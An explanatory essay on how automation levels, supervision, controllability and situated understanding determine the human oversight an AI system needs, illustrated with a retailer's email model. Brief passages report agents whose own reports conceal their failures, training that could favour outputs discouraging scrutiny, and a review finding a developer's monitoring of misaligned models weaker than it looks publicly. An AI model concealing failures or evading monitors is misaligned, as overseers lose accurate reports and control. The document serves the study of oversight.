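# System properties that determine how much human oversight an AI system requires

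## Autonomy, automation and human oversight: the basic concepts

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. Some systems need a lot of oversight and others hardly any. This depends partly on the system itself: how much it does alone, how quickly it acts, and whether its behaviour changes during use. It also depends on the system's surroundings, such as what its owner has connected it to and how much harm a mistake would do. Standards bodies and lawmakers describe the system's own properties with words like "automated" and "autonomous", but they do not all define these words in the same way.

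A retailer might use a language model to answer customers' emails in two ways. In one office, the model drafts each reply, and an employee reads it, edits it if necessary and sends it. In another, the same model sends its replies itself through the mail server. If the model promises a refund that the customer has no right to, the employee in the first office has a chance to remove the promise before the customer sees it. In the second office, the customer already has the promise in writing, and the retailer finds out when the customer asks for the money. The model makes the same mistakes at the same rate in both offices, but the second has to arrange separately for oversight that the first gets largely from the employee's review. Someone has to sample the sent mail, follow the complaints and be able to switch the sending off. Neither office could determine how much of this oversight it needs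 by testing the model alone.

### Levels of automation

A system's automation level is how much of a task it performs without outside intervention, from none to all. A common reference for the levels is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 22989. ISO and IEC are international bodies that write technical standards. A version of the standard's table of levels also appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition, identical in substance, of the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469. The table below lists the levels from lowest to highest, and its right-hand column applies each one to the retailer's mailbox.

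| Level | What the system does | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing by itself; the operator has full control | An employee writes and sends every reply |
| Assistance | Helps an operator | A program suggests the end of a sentence |
| Partial automation | Handles some sub-functions entirely, under the control of an external agent (a person or machine outside it) | The model drafts and the employee sends |
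| Conditional automation | Keeps up a specific job while an external agent stands ready to take over | The model sends, and an employee at the screen takes over when necessary |
| High automation | Performs parts of its mission with no outside intervention | The model deals with delivery questions alone; employees deal with complaints |
| Full automation | Performs the whole mission with no outside intervention | The model deals with all the mail |
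| Autonomy | Can change its own operating domain or goals, with nobody outside intervening or overseeing | The model starts ordering stock, or gives up answering customers in order to sell to them |

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. For the mailbox, it might be letters in English about orders from the past year.

According to a note to the table in TR 5469, the levels apply to the automated functions of a particular installation, with all its components. On a railway, these components include the equipment on the train and in the control room. So a model has no automation level by itself. The first office's mailbox is partially automated, while the second's is fully automated, or highly automated if employees still handle the complaints.

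The levels on the ladder are defined by three different criteria, so they do not quite form a single scale. Partial, high and full automation differ in how much of the job the system does. Conditional automation is defined by having somebody standing by. The top level, above full automation, depends only on whether the system can change what its job is. Suppose the model runs the whole mailbox while an employee watches every message go out. This arrangement fits the description of full automation and also, fairly well, that of conditional automation, but a manager would staff the office quite differently depending on which label they used.

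### Why a fully automated system is not "autonomous"

The ISO/IEC standard reserves the word "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant to work in, while nobody outside it intervenes, controls it or oversees it. Every system below this top level of automation is heteronomous, meaning that it operates under external constraints.

A fully automated system can work without intervention and still be heteronomous, because someone else sets its mission. The retailer decided that the model would answer customers' letters about certain products, and the model cannot change that decision, however long it runs unattended. The AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, describes heteronomous systems as a spectrum from direct control to no external control.

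The definitions do not fit together perfectly. ISO and IEC define an AI system as one that produces outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Read literally, this definition would hardly cover a system that had replaced those objectives with its own, so the top level of the scale would be almost empty. The definitions can be reconciled if people set the broad objective and the system revises the narrower goals beneath it, but the definitions do not specify how narrow those goals must be.

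In ordinary usage, autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement, and in that sense the second office's mailbox is very autonomous. EU legislators used the word this way in the AI Act, which defines an AI system as having "varying levels of autonomy", while the corresponding note in the ISO/IEC standard uses "varying levels of automation". Autonomy in the ISO/IEC sense should be called "strict autonomy" so that readers can tell the two meanings apart.

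Other writers distinguish autonomy from automation differently. Casanovas and Noriega (2025), in *Governance of artificial agency and AI value chains*, start from a definition used in defence and cybersecurity studies, in which autonomy results from delegating a decision to an entity authorised to act within specific boundaries. On this view, a system that follows rigid rules is only automated, while an autonomous one must put together possible courses of action and choose among them. A delivery robot that picks its own route would be autonomous by this definition but heteronomous in ISO/IEC's terms, since it did not choose to deliver parcels. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, starts near the strict sense, with the conditions a machine would have to meet to have goals of its own making that diverge from humanity's. Wheeler treats other systems called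 "autonomous" as a separate and arguably more pressing worry.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on general-purpose AI, defines autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction. It contrasts this with definitions based on the absence of human oversight and gives ISO/IEC's as an example. This is a little unfair, because the ISO/IEC definition also refers to what a system is capable of. The paper's proposal to use separate levels for supervision and capability is still a good one, because it distinguishes a capable system under close supervision from a weak system with none.

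The strict sense of "autonomous" can mislead anyone arranging oversight, because it depends on who chose the system's goal, not on whether anyone is monitoring it. A supplier can truthfully call a product "heteronomous", and so "not autonomous", even when no person has looked at its output for months.

The definitions are stable for now. BSI, the British standards body, lists the 2022 edition from ISO/IEC as current and under review. A draft first amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds vocabulary for generative AI, such as "large language model" and "prompt", but does not change the entries on autonomy, automation and heteronomy. Voting on it closed in November 2025, and publication is due in March 2027. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, according to the entry for *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* from DIN, the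 German standards institute.

### Properties that place a system on the spectrum

A level is a summary, and overseers need to know what went into it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 brings up three aspects of a system in its discussion of automation levels:

- **External supervision.** A "supervisor" validates or approves the system's decisions. It may be a technical control function or a person. The technical kind is not feasible in some situations, for instance when the decisions are highly complex or the system has learned new behaviours.
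- **Responsiveness.** This is whether and how fast a system notices, reacts to and anticipates changes around it. TR 5469 only names it as relevant to safety.
- **Adaptability.** Some machine-learning systems change their own behaviour over time and even acquire new functions. They can then deviate from their original specification, and engineers find them difficult to validate.

*Systematic Comparison of Software Agents and Digital Twins* (2023), a study of industrial software, draws on a review by Müller and colleagues, whose list of what makes a system autonomous also includes perception of the environment, goal orientation and proactive planning. Perception matters to overseers because it affects what one can call situated understanding, meaning how complete, usable and certain the system's model of its surroundings is. The mail model has the customer's letter and perhaps the order history,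 but no information that the warehouse flooded last night.

The same paper describes an autonomous system as one that pursues its goals without an outside trigger. This relates to persistence, which is whether a system keeps operating after a task or triggering event is over. If the model answers one letter and stops, the office has a natural moment to check its work, but that moment disappears if the model also goes looking for old letters to follow up. The strict definition of autonomy already includes the choice of goals.

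Self-assessment, a system's ability to judge its own performance, becomes relevant with conditional automation, where an employee takes over when necessary. Someone has to notice when a takeover is needed, and an office that leaves this to the model relies on it to identify the letters it is likely to get wrong.

These properties can vary separately. A thermostat reacts within minutes but doesn't learn or change its target. A program that plans a month of purchases may react slowly but decide far more. Rating each system's autonomy with a single number would obscure what its overseers have to do.

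### In, on and out of the loop

The terms for a person's position relative to a system refer to the "loop" in which the system observes, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens. A person *on the loop* watches while the system acts and can step in. When people are *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene, although somebody may look at the results later. The employee in the first office is in the loop, while the staff in the second are out of it unless somebody follows the outgoing mail closely enough to stop it.

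The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, describes a US Defense Department directive that distinguishes three kinds of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator can intervene. An autonomous weapon needs no further intervention once someone activates it. The civilian scale from Oak Ridge National Laboratory has similar final levels, "human supervisor" followed by "machine only".

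The institute notes that a semi-autonomous weapon may run largely unsupervised after an operator has chosen the target, and may even determine the means and timing of the attack. A person is then in the loop for the choice of target but not for the decisions that follow, so the phrase "human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies the decision. In the first office, the employee approves the wording of each reply, but if the model also sorts the inbox, no one approves which customers have to wait.

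Being on the loop is difficult, and a system that formally has human oversight may not be supervised effectively. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while driving itself. A safety driver was behind the wheel to intervene if necessary, but police later concluded that the driver had most likely been watching a television programme for the twenty minutes before the crash. The car had no function for alerting the driver, who braked about a second after the impact.

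Human intervention can also make things worse. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know that there is black ice on the road, cannot understand why the car is driving so cautiously, and takes control. The driver is attentive and able to override the car, but lacks the information it is acting on. A control is of little use to an overseer who cannot tell when to use it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) addresses the machine's side of the problem. The specification covers how observable a system's state is, the process and cost of transferring control from one party to another, and what happens if there is uncertainty during the transfer.

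### Capability, permissions and possible harm

Disputes about oversight often run together what a system can do, what its deployer lets it do, and how much harm it could cause.

Capability is a property of the system that covers both what it can attempt and how well it performs. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) makes this point in arguing against measuring autonomy by degree of supervision alone. Its three metrics are whether a robot has the capabilities its task requires, how reliable it is and how responsive it is. The model has the same capability in both mail offices. Both copies can write a refund promise, and both could probably write a passable contract if asked.

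Permissions are the data, tools and actions that a deployer lets a system use. They are the "specific boundaries" in the definition that Casanovas and Noriega quote, and the two offices differ in them, since only one model may send mail. A deployer can withdraw a permission in a minute, whereas a capability usually stays until somebody replaces or retrains the model. Capability still matters, because permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and a retailer that set them for last year's model may find them too generous for its successor.

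The harm a system could do also depends on its environment, and it need not rise with the system's capability. A ten-line script with permission to delete a retailer's customer database has almost no capability, yet it could put the retailer out of business. The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. If the retailer has a backup, it loses an afternoon restoring the data.

Some scales define their levels partly by how much harm the system's acts could do. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposal for companies' information systems, has a supervised level at which the system recommends acts from a fixed catalogue and a person decides. At the next level, the system carries out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and escalates anything outside its domain. The level above that is the first to allow acts of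 high criticality, within a bounded domain and subject to a rule on reversibility. This is a sensible policy for granting permissions but an odd way to describe a system, because the requirements attached to a piece of software would change when its owner put it in charge of something more serious, even if its code stayed the same.

Possible harm can also change when nothing else does. If the retailer begins to sell medicines, the model in the second office has the same properties and the same permission to send mail, but a wrong answer about a dose can now put a customer in hospital.

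## External supervision: who or what watches the system and can step in

External supervision covers both monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed. For example, a retailer that lets a language model answer questions about medicines needs a person or another system to catch a wrong dose before the customer takes it. Some texts call this external monitoring, a slightly unfortunate name because a supervisor who can only monitor the system can't stop an error.

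For supervision to work, the system must expose information about what it is doing, and a supervisor must notice a problem, decide what to do and intervene. The system must then reach a safe state, one in which it does no harm, such as stopped or read-only. An error gets through if any of these steps fails.

### What breaks at each step

The information an overseer needs may be missing, late or scattered across several programs. Some of it shows up only in aggregate, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Each refund promise in the retailer's mail may look normal even when the month's total does not. With agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many steps with software tools, overseers can instead receive too much information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe plans, reasoning traces and tool calls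 that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. An agent's own report can also conceal its failures, so an overseer who reads only that report may miss them.

Gaube and colleagues treat noticing errors as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. An overseer who acts on weak evidence will catch more errors but also object to more good outputs. Cluttered screens and long hours of passive watching make cues easier to miss, and an overseer can also misread a relevant cue after seeing it.

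Whether the overseer decides to act depends on their position as well as their judgement. In a worked example of a hiring system, Gaube and colleagues found two people formally responsible for oversight and a risk that neither would take responsibility. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance also weaken oversight. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted or drunk) and the will to do the job properly. A clerk who has to clear 500 letters by noon may well lack that control and will.

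To intervene, an overseer needs authority, skill and enough time, which depends on how fast the system acts. An intervention can also be too disruptive to use readily. If the only control stops all outgoing mail, an employee will hesitate to use it over one doubtful letter on the busiest day of the year.

Finally, stopping a system is not always safe. A heavy machine keeps moving after its controller has switched over, so the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 calls for detection while a safe state can still be reached. The mailbox also has this problem to some degree. If an employee pauses it, letters already sent cannot be taken back, and a customer who asked whether two medicines are safe together gets no answer from it during the pause.

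### A formula for the errors that supervision stops

For a first estimate, an overseer can multiply three chances:

> share of errors stopped = chance of noticing × chance of acting in time × chance that the intervention works

Missing information lowers the share of errors an employee notices, and a slow or reluctant decision lowers the share of those acted on in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee notices 90% of the model's errors and acts in time on 80% of those, and that the intervention then works 95% of the time. Supervision stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about 68%, of the errors. Of 1,000 wrong letters, the employee notices 900, acts in time on 720 and stops 684. The other 316 reach customers, even though each of the three rates is at least 80%.

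The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so it matters which factor a retailer pays to improve. In this example, always noticing would raise the share to 76%, while always acting in time would raise it to about 86%.

Each factor has to be estimated from only the cases that passed the previous step. If subtle errors come to light late, a retailer that times its staff only on obvious errors will overestimate the second factor, and therefore the product of all the factors.

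The formula also leaves out the errors that supervisors add. In TR 5469's example, a driver on black ice intervenes in time and with full effect, but overrides a correct decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model writes 10,000 letters, of which 200 are wrong. Stopping 68% of the errors removes about 137 of them. If the employee also spoils 1% of the 9,800 good letters, that adds 98 errors, so the net reduction is only 39. The net reduction shrinks as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good letters to spoil.

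### When the supervisor is a machine

TR 5469 describes two main ways to build a technical supervisor. In the first, a monitor watches the AI component and switches to a simpler back-up when something looks unsafe. The back-up may be another controller or may just cut the power. The monitor can check the inputs for data unlike the training data, because the model's behaviour on such data is untested. It can also compare the outputs with a known boundary or with a second model's output.

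The second design, which engineers sometimes call a safety cage, constrains the AI component all the time. A function built without AI determines the range of acceptable outputs for a given input, called the "safe envelope", and limits the component to it. In the mailbox, a fixed rule could cap every refund at the price the customer paid, regardless of any promise in the letter.

A cage, which restricts a component's outputs, has several drawbacks. If it is too tight, it effectively dictates the component's behaviour, and the owner gains nothing from using AI. For moving machinery, capping commands is usually not enough, because the danger depends on the machine's state, which responds to commands with a delay. Engineers can instead use control theory to calculate a region of states that the machine will not leave under a non-AI controller, but such regions tend to be conservative. Someone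 must also define "safe", which is easy for the size of a refund but harder for a letter about side effects, because no simple range of outputs separates a helpful letter from a misleading one.

An owner might therefore use a second AI model as the monitor. Engineers then have to show how independent it is of the first, because two models that miss the same errors offer little more protection than one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives some idea of how much machine reviewers differ. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The medicine letters are open to the same kind of error, since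 a reply can leave out a warning without saying anything false. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many the systems raised while catching the 93 errors.

The technical report's alternative is a human supervisor assisted by a second system, such as a simulation that displays the likely outcomes of different decisions. A display of the car's stopping distance at various speeds might have kept the driver on the black ice from taking over.

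### Controllability: what the system must allow

A supervisor can only intervene if the system accepts the intervention. ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, either an authorised human or another external agent, intervene in an AI system's functioning. The system must be able to represent its states to the controller, and to accept and execute instructions that move it from one state to another. The table gives the main terms, with examples from the mailbox.

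| Term | Meaning | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control | The "pause sending" button |
| Span of control | The subset of control points that serve a specific purpose | For refunds: the cap on amounts and the button that holds a letter |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points | An employee logs in as duty supervisor |
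| Disengagement | A controller releases a set of control points | The employee logs out |
| System state | A stage or phase of operation that a controller can recognise from parameters and visible behaviour | Sending, drafting only, paused |
| State transition | A change of state once some condition holds, such as an intervention | From sending to drafting only |

Engagement and disengagement together make up a transfer of control. The transfer hands over the control points without applying any control, so it does not improve safety by itself. If one employee logs out at 5:00 and the next logs in at 5:10, the mailbox's controls still work during those ten minutes, but nobody is logged in to use them.

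ISO and IEC class every uncertain state as unsafe. A retailer that cannot tell whether the mailbox is still sending messages should therefore treat it as unsafe. ISO and IEC also define an out-of-control state, in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because of a broken connection or exhausted resources. A pause button that depends on the same server as the model could fail when the model does.

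The specification recommends states that last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe, and that a defined set of operations can produce. These criteria suit a railway signal better than an agent halfway through a task. If an employee stops an agent after it has issued a refund but before it has recorded it, the accounts are wrong and the customer may be refunded twice. Software engineers prevent such half-finished states with atomic operations, which either happen completely or not at all, but someone has to build these in before anyone needs to stop the agent.

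TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Controllability alone isn't sufficient, because a system that can be paused is still unsupervised if nobody is watching it.

### Whether overseers catch errors

Human overseers miss a lot, according to the studies that Mitchell and colleagues collect, although they report hardly any effect sizes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of computer-use agents. Participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface made people faster and more confident at finding errors, but not more accurate.

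Professionals take shortcuts as well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), cited by Mitchell and colleagues, is a qualitative study of software developers who use agents. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study doesn't report how often developers caught errors. According to its literature review, most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, which is a reason for caution about nearly every number here.

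*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) helps to explain the misses. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs while overseeing coding agents, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their detection of defects varied substantially. A manager therefore cannot estimate how likely overseers are to notice a defect by asking how sure they are.

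Medical studies have also measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments with AI. These counts are descriptive because the sample had become too small for the planned statistical analysis.

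*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a randomised crossover trial of pathologists with and without AI assistance. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of these (0.2% of all observations) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy improved more often than it fell. This is evidence that a good system can help experts without often misleading them.

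Both percentages are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so neither measures the chance that an expert notices an error. If an AI makes a mistake in only 0.2% of cases, an expert who accepts every mistake will still show a rate of 0.2%. To fill in the formula, researchers would have to report what share of the AI's errors the experts rejected.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other trials that compare doctors, AI and the two together. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone. In two later trials, doctors did better with AI than without it, but did not automatically outperform the AI alone. The doctors in these trials used the AI as an adviser and were not there to veto its errors. Still, the results undermine the assumption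 that a system with an expert added always does better than the system alone.

Explanations are not a dependable remedy either. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, also covered in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. AI assistance can also help and harm at the same time, as in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

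People catch some things that machines miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces the corrections made by a human and several AI agents over three experiments. The human's catches of errors introduced by others made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, and the lead agent's made up 18%, 25% and 22%. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the human could check whether results made physical and scientific sense. The human also made mistakes, and the lead agent once corrected the human's claim that no data existed yet by pointing to the files on disk. These shares exclude errors that nobody caught.

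The task itself may leave overseers too little time to check every output. Faas and colleagues gave people with experience in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or focusing on borderline grades.

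### How oversight wears down the overseer

A supervisor's chance of noticing a problem can also fall over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In the short run, people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. In the longer run, they may lose the skill that made them useful supervisors. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the rare moments when they have to take over, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

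Mitchell et al. and Gaube et al. both cite a study of endoscopists at several centres as evidence that doctors can lose skill after working with AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Mitchell et al. also cite developers' own accounts of boredom and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. These seem to me weaker support for a claim about professional overseers.

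Mitchell and colleagues consider an obvious objection to this argument, that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search engine results.

They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it does not establish how quickly or how much overseers' performance declines.

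Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour outputs that discourage scrutiny. They present this as a risk but do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers check whether overseers are still noticing errors by planting known errors in a system's output and counting how many each overseer catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with artificial images of threats. If an overseer misses several errors in a row, the employer can respond with a break, a change of duties or retraining. The method estimates the first factor of the formula directly, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could misuse the results.

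### What outsiders can learn about a developer's monitoring

AI developers supervise the models they use internally, and outsiders have trouble judging how well. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of safeguard for internal use. Asynchronous monitoring reviews a model's actions after they happen. Blocking interventions include closed-off computing environments, reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that stop an action. The distinction matters for the formula because asynchronous monitoring may detect nearly everything and still come too late, unless the damage is slow or reversible.

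*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment that the evaluation group METR published in October. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from it low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

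Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgement solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR did not test the monitoring. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Even a light review of internal material changed the assessment, which is a reason to discount what any developer's public documents suggest about its supervision.

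### Whether the argument is circular

TR 5469 describes the level of automation as the extent to which a system functions independently of human supervision and control. A critic could object that this makes the level useless for deciding how much supervision a system needs. If an employee watches the second office's mailbox, the system's level drops and it appears to need less supervision, but the need returns when the employee leaves. Using the level to set supervision would therefore mean removing supervision from systems that have it and adding it to systems that don't.

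Separating existing supervision from required supervision resolves the problem. Existing supervision is who watches an installation, what they can see and what they can stop. Required supervision is a judgement about what there ought to be, based on what the system would do if nobody intervened, its permissions and the harm that could follow. The employee's arrival changes only the existing supervision. If the medicine letters need checking before they are sent, and the retailer only reads a sample every Friday, the shortfall is the same however the system is labelled. ISO/IEC likewise treat controllability as important at every level of automation.

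This reply works only if the retailer can judge the system apart from its supervisor. In the first office, the letters that customers receive reflect the work of both the model and the employee. To learn what the model would do alone, the retailer has to keep the model's unedited drafts.

A rule triggered only by the level of automation is still open to the objection. If a regulator required oversight only for "full automation", a company could avoid the requirement by having an inattentive employee watch the screen and calling the system conditionally automated, even if the employee never stopped an error.

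Existing supervision can also change how much oversight a system requires over time, for example if a supplier retrains the model on careless approvals and its error rate rises. A retailer can track this by measuring the error rate in the drafts again. Because the effect is causal, it does not make the definitions circular.

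## Situated understanding: how well the system models its surroundings

Some errors in the retailer's unedited drafts come from bad writing. Others come from the model's poor situated understanding, which leads it to write a good answer to a situation the customer isn't in. The mailbox's surroundings are the customer, the order, the warehouse and the products. The language model builds a picture of them from the letter and any records it can look up. That picture may be incomplete or uncertain, or the model may fail to use it.

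### Complete, usable and certain

A system's picture of its surroundings is incomplete if it lacks something the task depends on. Suppose a customer writes to a shop to ask whether a cough syrup is safe, and also takes tablets bought elsewhere. The tablets appear in neither the letter nor the order history, so the system answers that the syrup is safe. A more capable system would make the same mistake unless it asked the customer, and so would an employee who checked the draft against the same records.

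A system can also have the right fact and fail to act on it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports clear examples from a test of simple questions. In 132 cases, mostly involving the smallest models, a model made a mistake in carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. Other models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the question had changed its key condition.

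Certainty is how well the evidence supports each part of the system's picture of its surroundings. A stock count from a minute ago and one from three days ago look the same in a database field, and a system that treats both as fact will promise deliveries that the warehouse can't make. Confidence in a single answer is a separate property that falls under self-assessment.

The remedies differ too. More data helps when the model's picture is incomplete, but not when the model ignores the data it has. Adding dates to the stock figures helps only if the model or an employee uses them.

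### Endsley's three levels of situation awareness

Researchers studied this property in people, mostly pilots and air traffic controllers, long before they studied it in machines. The best-known account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a US Air Force book, applies these levels to machines as well as people. The table adapts the book's list for machines to the mailbox.

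| Level | What the system needs to know | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Whether its data are valid, what its tasks and goals are, and what its human partner is doing | The letter names two medicines, and the duty pharmacist is at lunch |
| Comprehending | What its tasks mean for its goals, its surroundings and the human's work, and whether it can do them | The medicines may interact, so a pharmacist has to check the answer |
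| Projecting | Its plans and the actions likely to follow | The customer will probably take both tonight |

Completeness mainly concerns perception, while usability depends on comprehension and projection. Certainty affects all three levels, because an uncertain stock figure makes the delivery date projected from it uncertain too.

In Endsley's account, awareness is relative to a task and its goals. A model can have enough information to answer delivery questions but far too little for questions about medicines. When the retailer began to sell medicines, the possible harm rose and, separately, the model's information became less adequate. A retailer that considered only the harm might add a second signature to each letter, even though the model needed a list of the customer's tablets.

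Psychologists disagree about the account. Zacharias and colleagues also describe a rival framework, from Ulric Neisser, in which a person's expectations guide what they explore, and they revise those expectations based on what they find. This framework is a better fit for an agent that can look things up than for a model that only receives a letter. An agent with permission to ask "Are you taking anything else?" can correct its own understanding of the situation if something prompts it to ask.

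### The operating domain

A system needs to understand only the conditions it will work in, so designers specify an operating domain. For a self-driving car, this might be motorways in dry weather. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* applies the idea to company software, where each policy has a "validity domain". A car that leaves its domain has to reach a condition of minimal risk, and the software equivalent is to roll back to a stable state.

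A system's operating domain is the set of circumstances it can cope with, while its permissions are the actions it may take. The mailbox system may be allowed to issue refunds, but a letter in Polish is outside its domain if the retailer has tested the system only in English. Narrow permissions limit the damage when such a letter gets through.

In its healthcare guidance, *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment*, the University of York asks designers to define the domain from how people actually do the work, though designers often start from how it ought to be done. Its example is an autonomous infusion pump, which still needs a nurse if the patient unexpectedly gets worse, so the nurse is part of the conditions the pump works in. For the mailbox, the retailer would do better to read last month's letters than to list the questions customers should be asking. The letters will include three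 orders in one message, photographs of crushed boxes and questions about a customer's mother's prescription.

### Why complex surroundings and vague specifications make safety hard to show

A system can do harm without malfunctioning. According to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for the safety of road vehicles' intended functions, an acceptably safe vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or performance as well as from failures. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Similarly, every component can work as built and the model can still tell a customer that a syrup is safe without asking about other medicines, because nobody specified that it should ask.

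This is such a problem for AI, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, because people often use AI precisely where the surroundings are too complex to analyse and describe in full, and development may begin with vague goals. "Answer customers helpfully and safely" is an example. Engineers normally show that a system is safe by showing that its safety functions do what the specification requires. With a vague specification, they can't say exactly what those functions are, and even the tolerable level of risk becomes hard to define.

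According to TR 5469, engineers can make the specification complete enough by writing it in extreme detail, by covering the whole environment, for example with training data, or by doing both. Neither method is easy, because each relevant fact multiplies the number of possible situations. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts matter to a letter about medicines, such as whether the patient is a child, is pregnant or has a kidney disease. These facts can combine in about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) ways. At 10,000 letters a month, the retailer would need almost nine years to receive that many letters, and most would repeat the common combinations.

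A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, but its errors can still seem random in surroundings where inputs rarely repeat. Safety engineers have long used statistics for random hardware failures, but TR 5469 describes applying them to the operating environment as relatively novel. The environment may also change after testing, which is a question of the system's adaptability.

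### An attempt to measure awareness in air traffic control

One way to measure a person's situation awareness is to ask them to rate it, but people can't rate their awareness of something they never noticed. Another is to freeze a simulation, blank the radar screen and ask the person what the traffic is doing and what it will do next.

A machine needs a different method if the aim is to inspect its abilities directly. Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*, applied an existing framework to AISA, an experimental assistant for air traffic controllers. AISA stores the traffic situation as a network of facts, applies expert rules to it, and uses machine learning to predict conflicts between aircraft. The framework has seven conditions. The system has to:

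- turn measurements into meaningful properties, such as an aircraft's altitude;
- do so robustly, even with faulty inputs;
- judge whether the values are desirable;
- react appropriately;
- keep a history of the values;
- assess how well it meets its goals;
- track how its performance changes over time.

Combinations of these conditions, with further requirements, define six levels of awareness from 0 to 5.

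AISA reached level 5, the top level, but only "conditionally". It met every condition except robustness, which it met only in part because its checks miss some faulty inputs. Since the framework requires robustness even at level 0, AISA reaches the top level if partial robustness counts, but otherwise doesn't fully reach even the bottom one.

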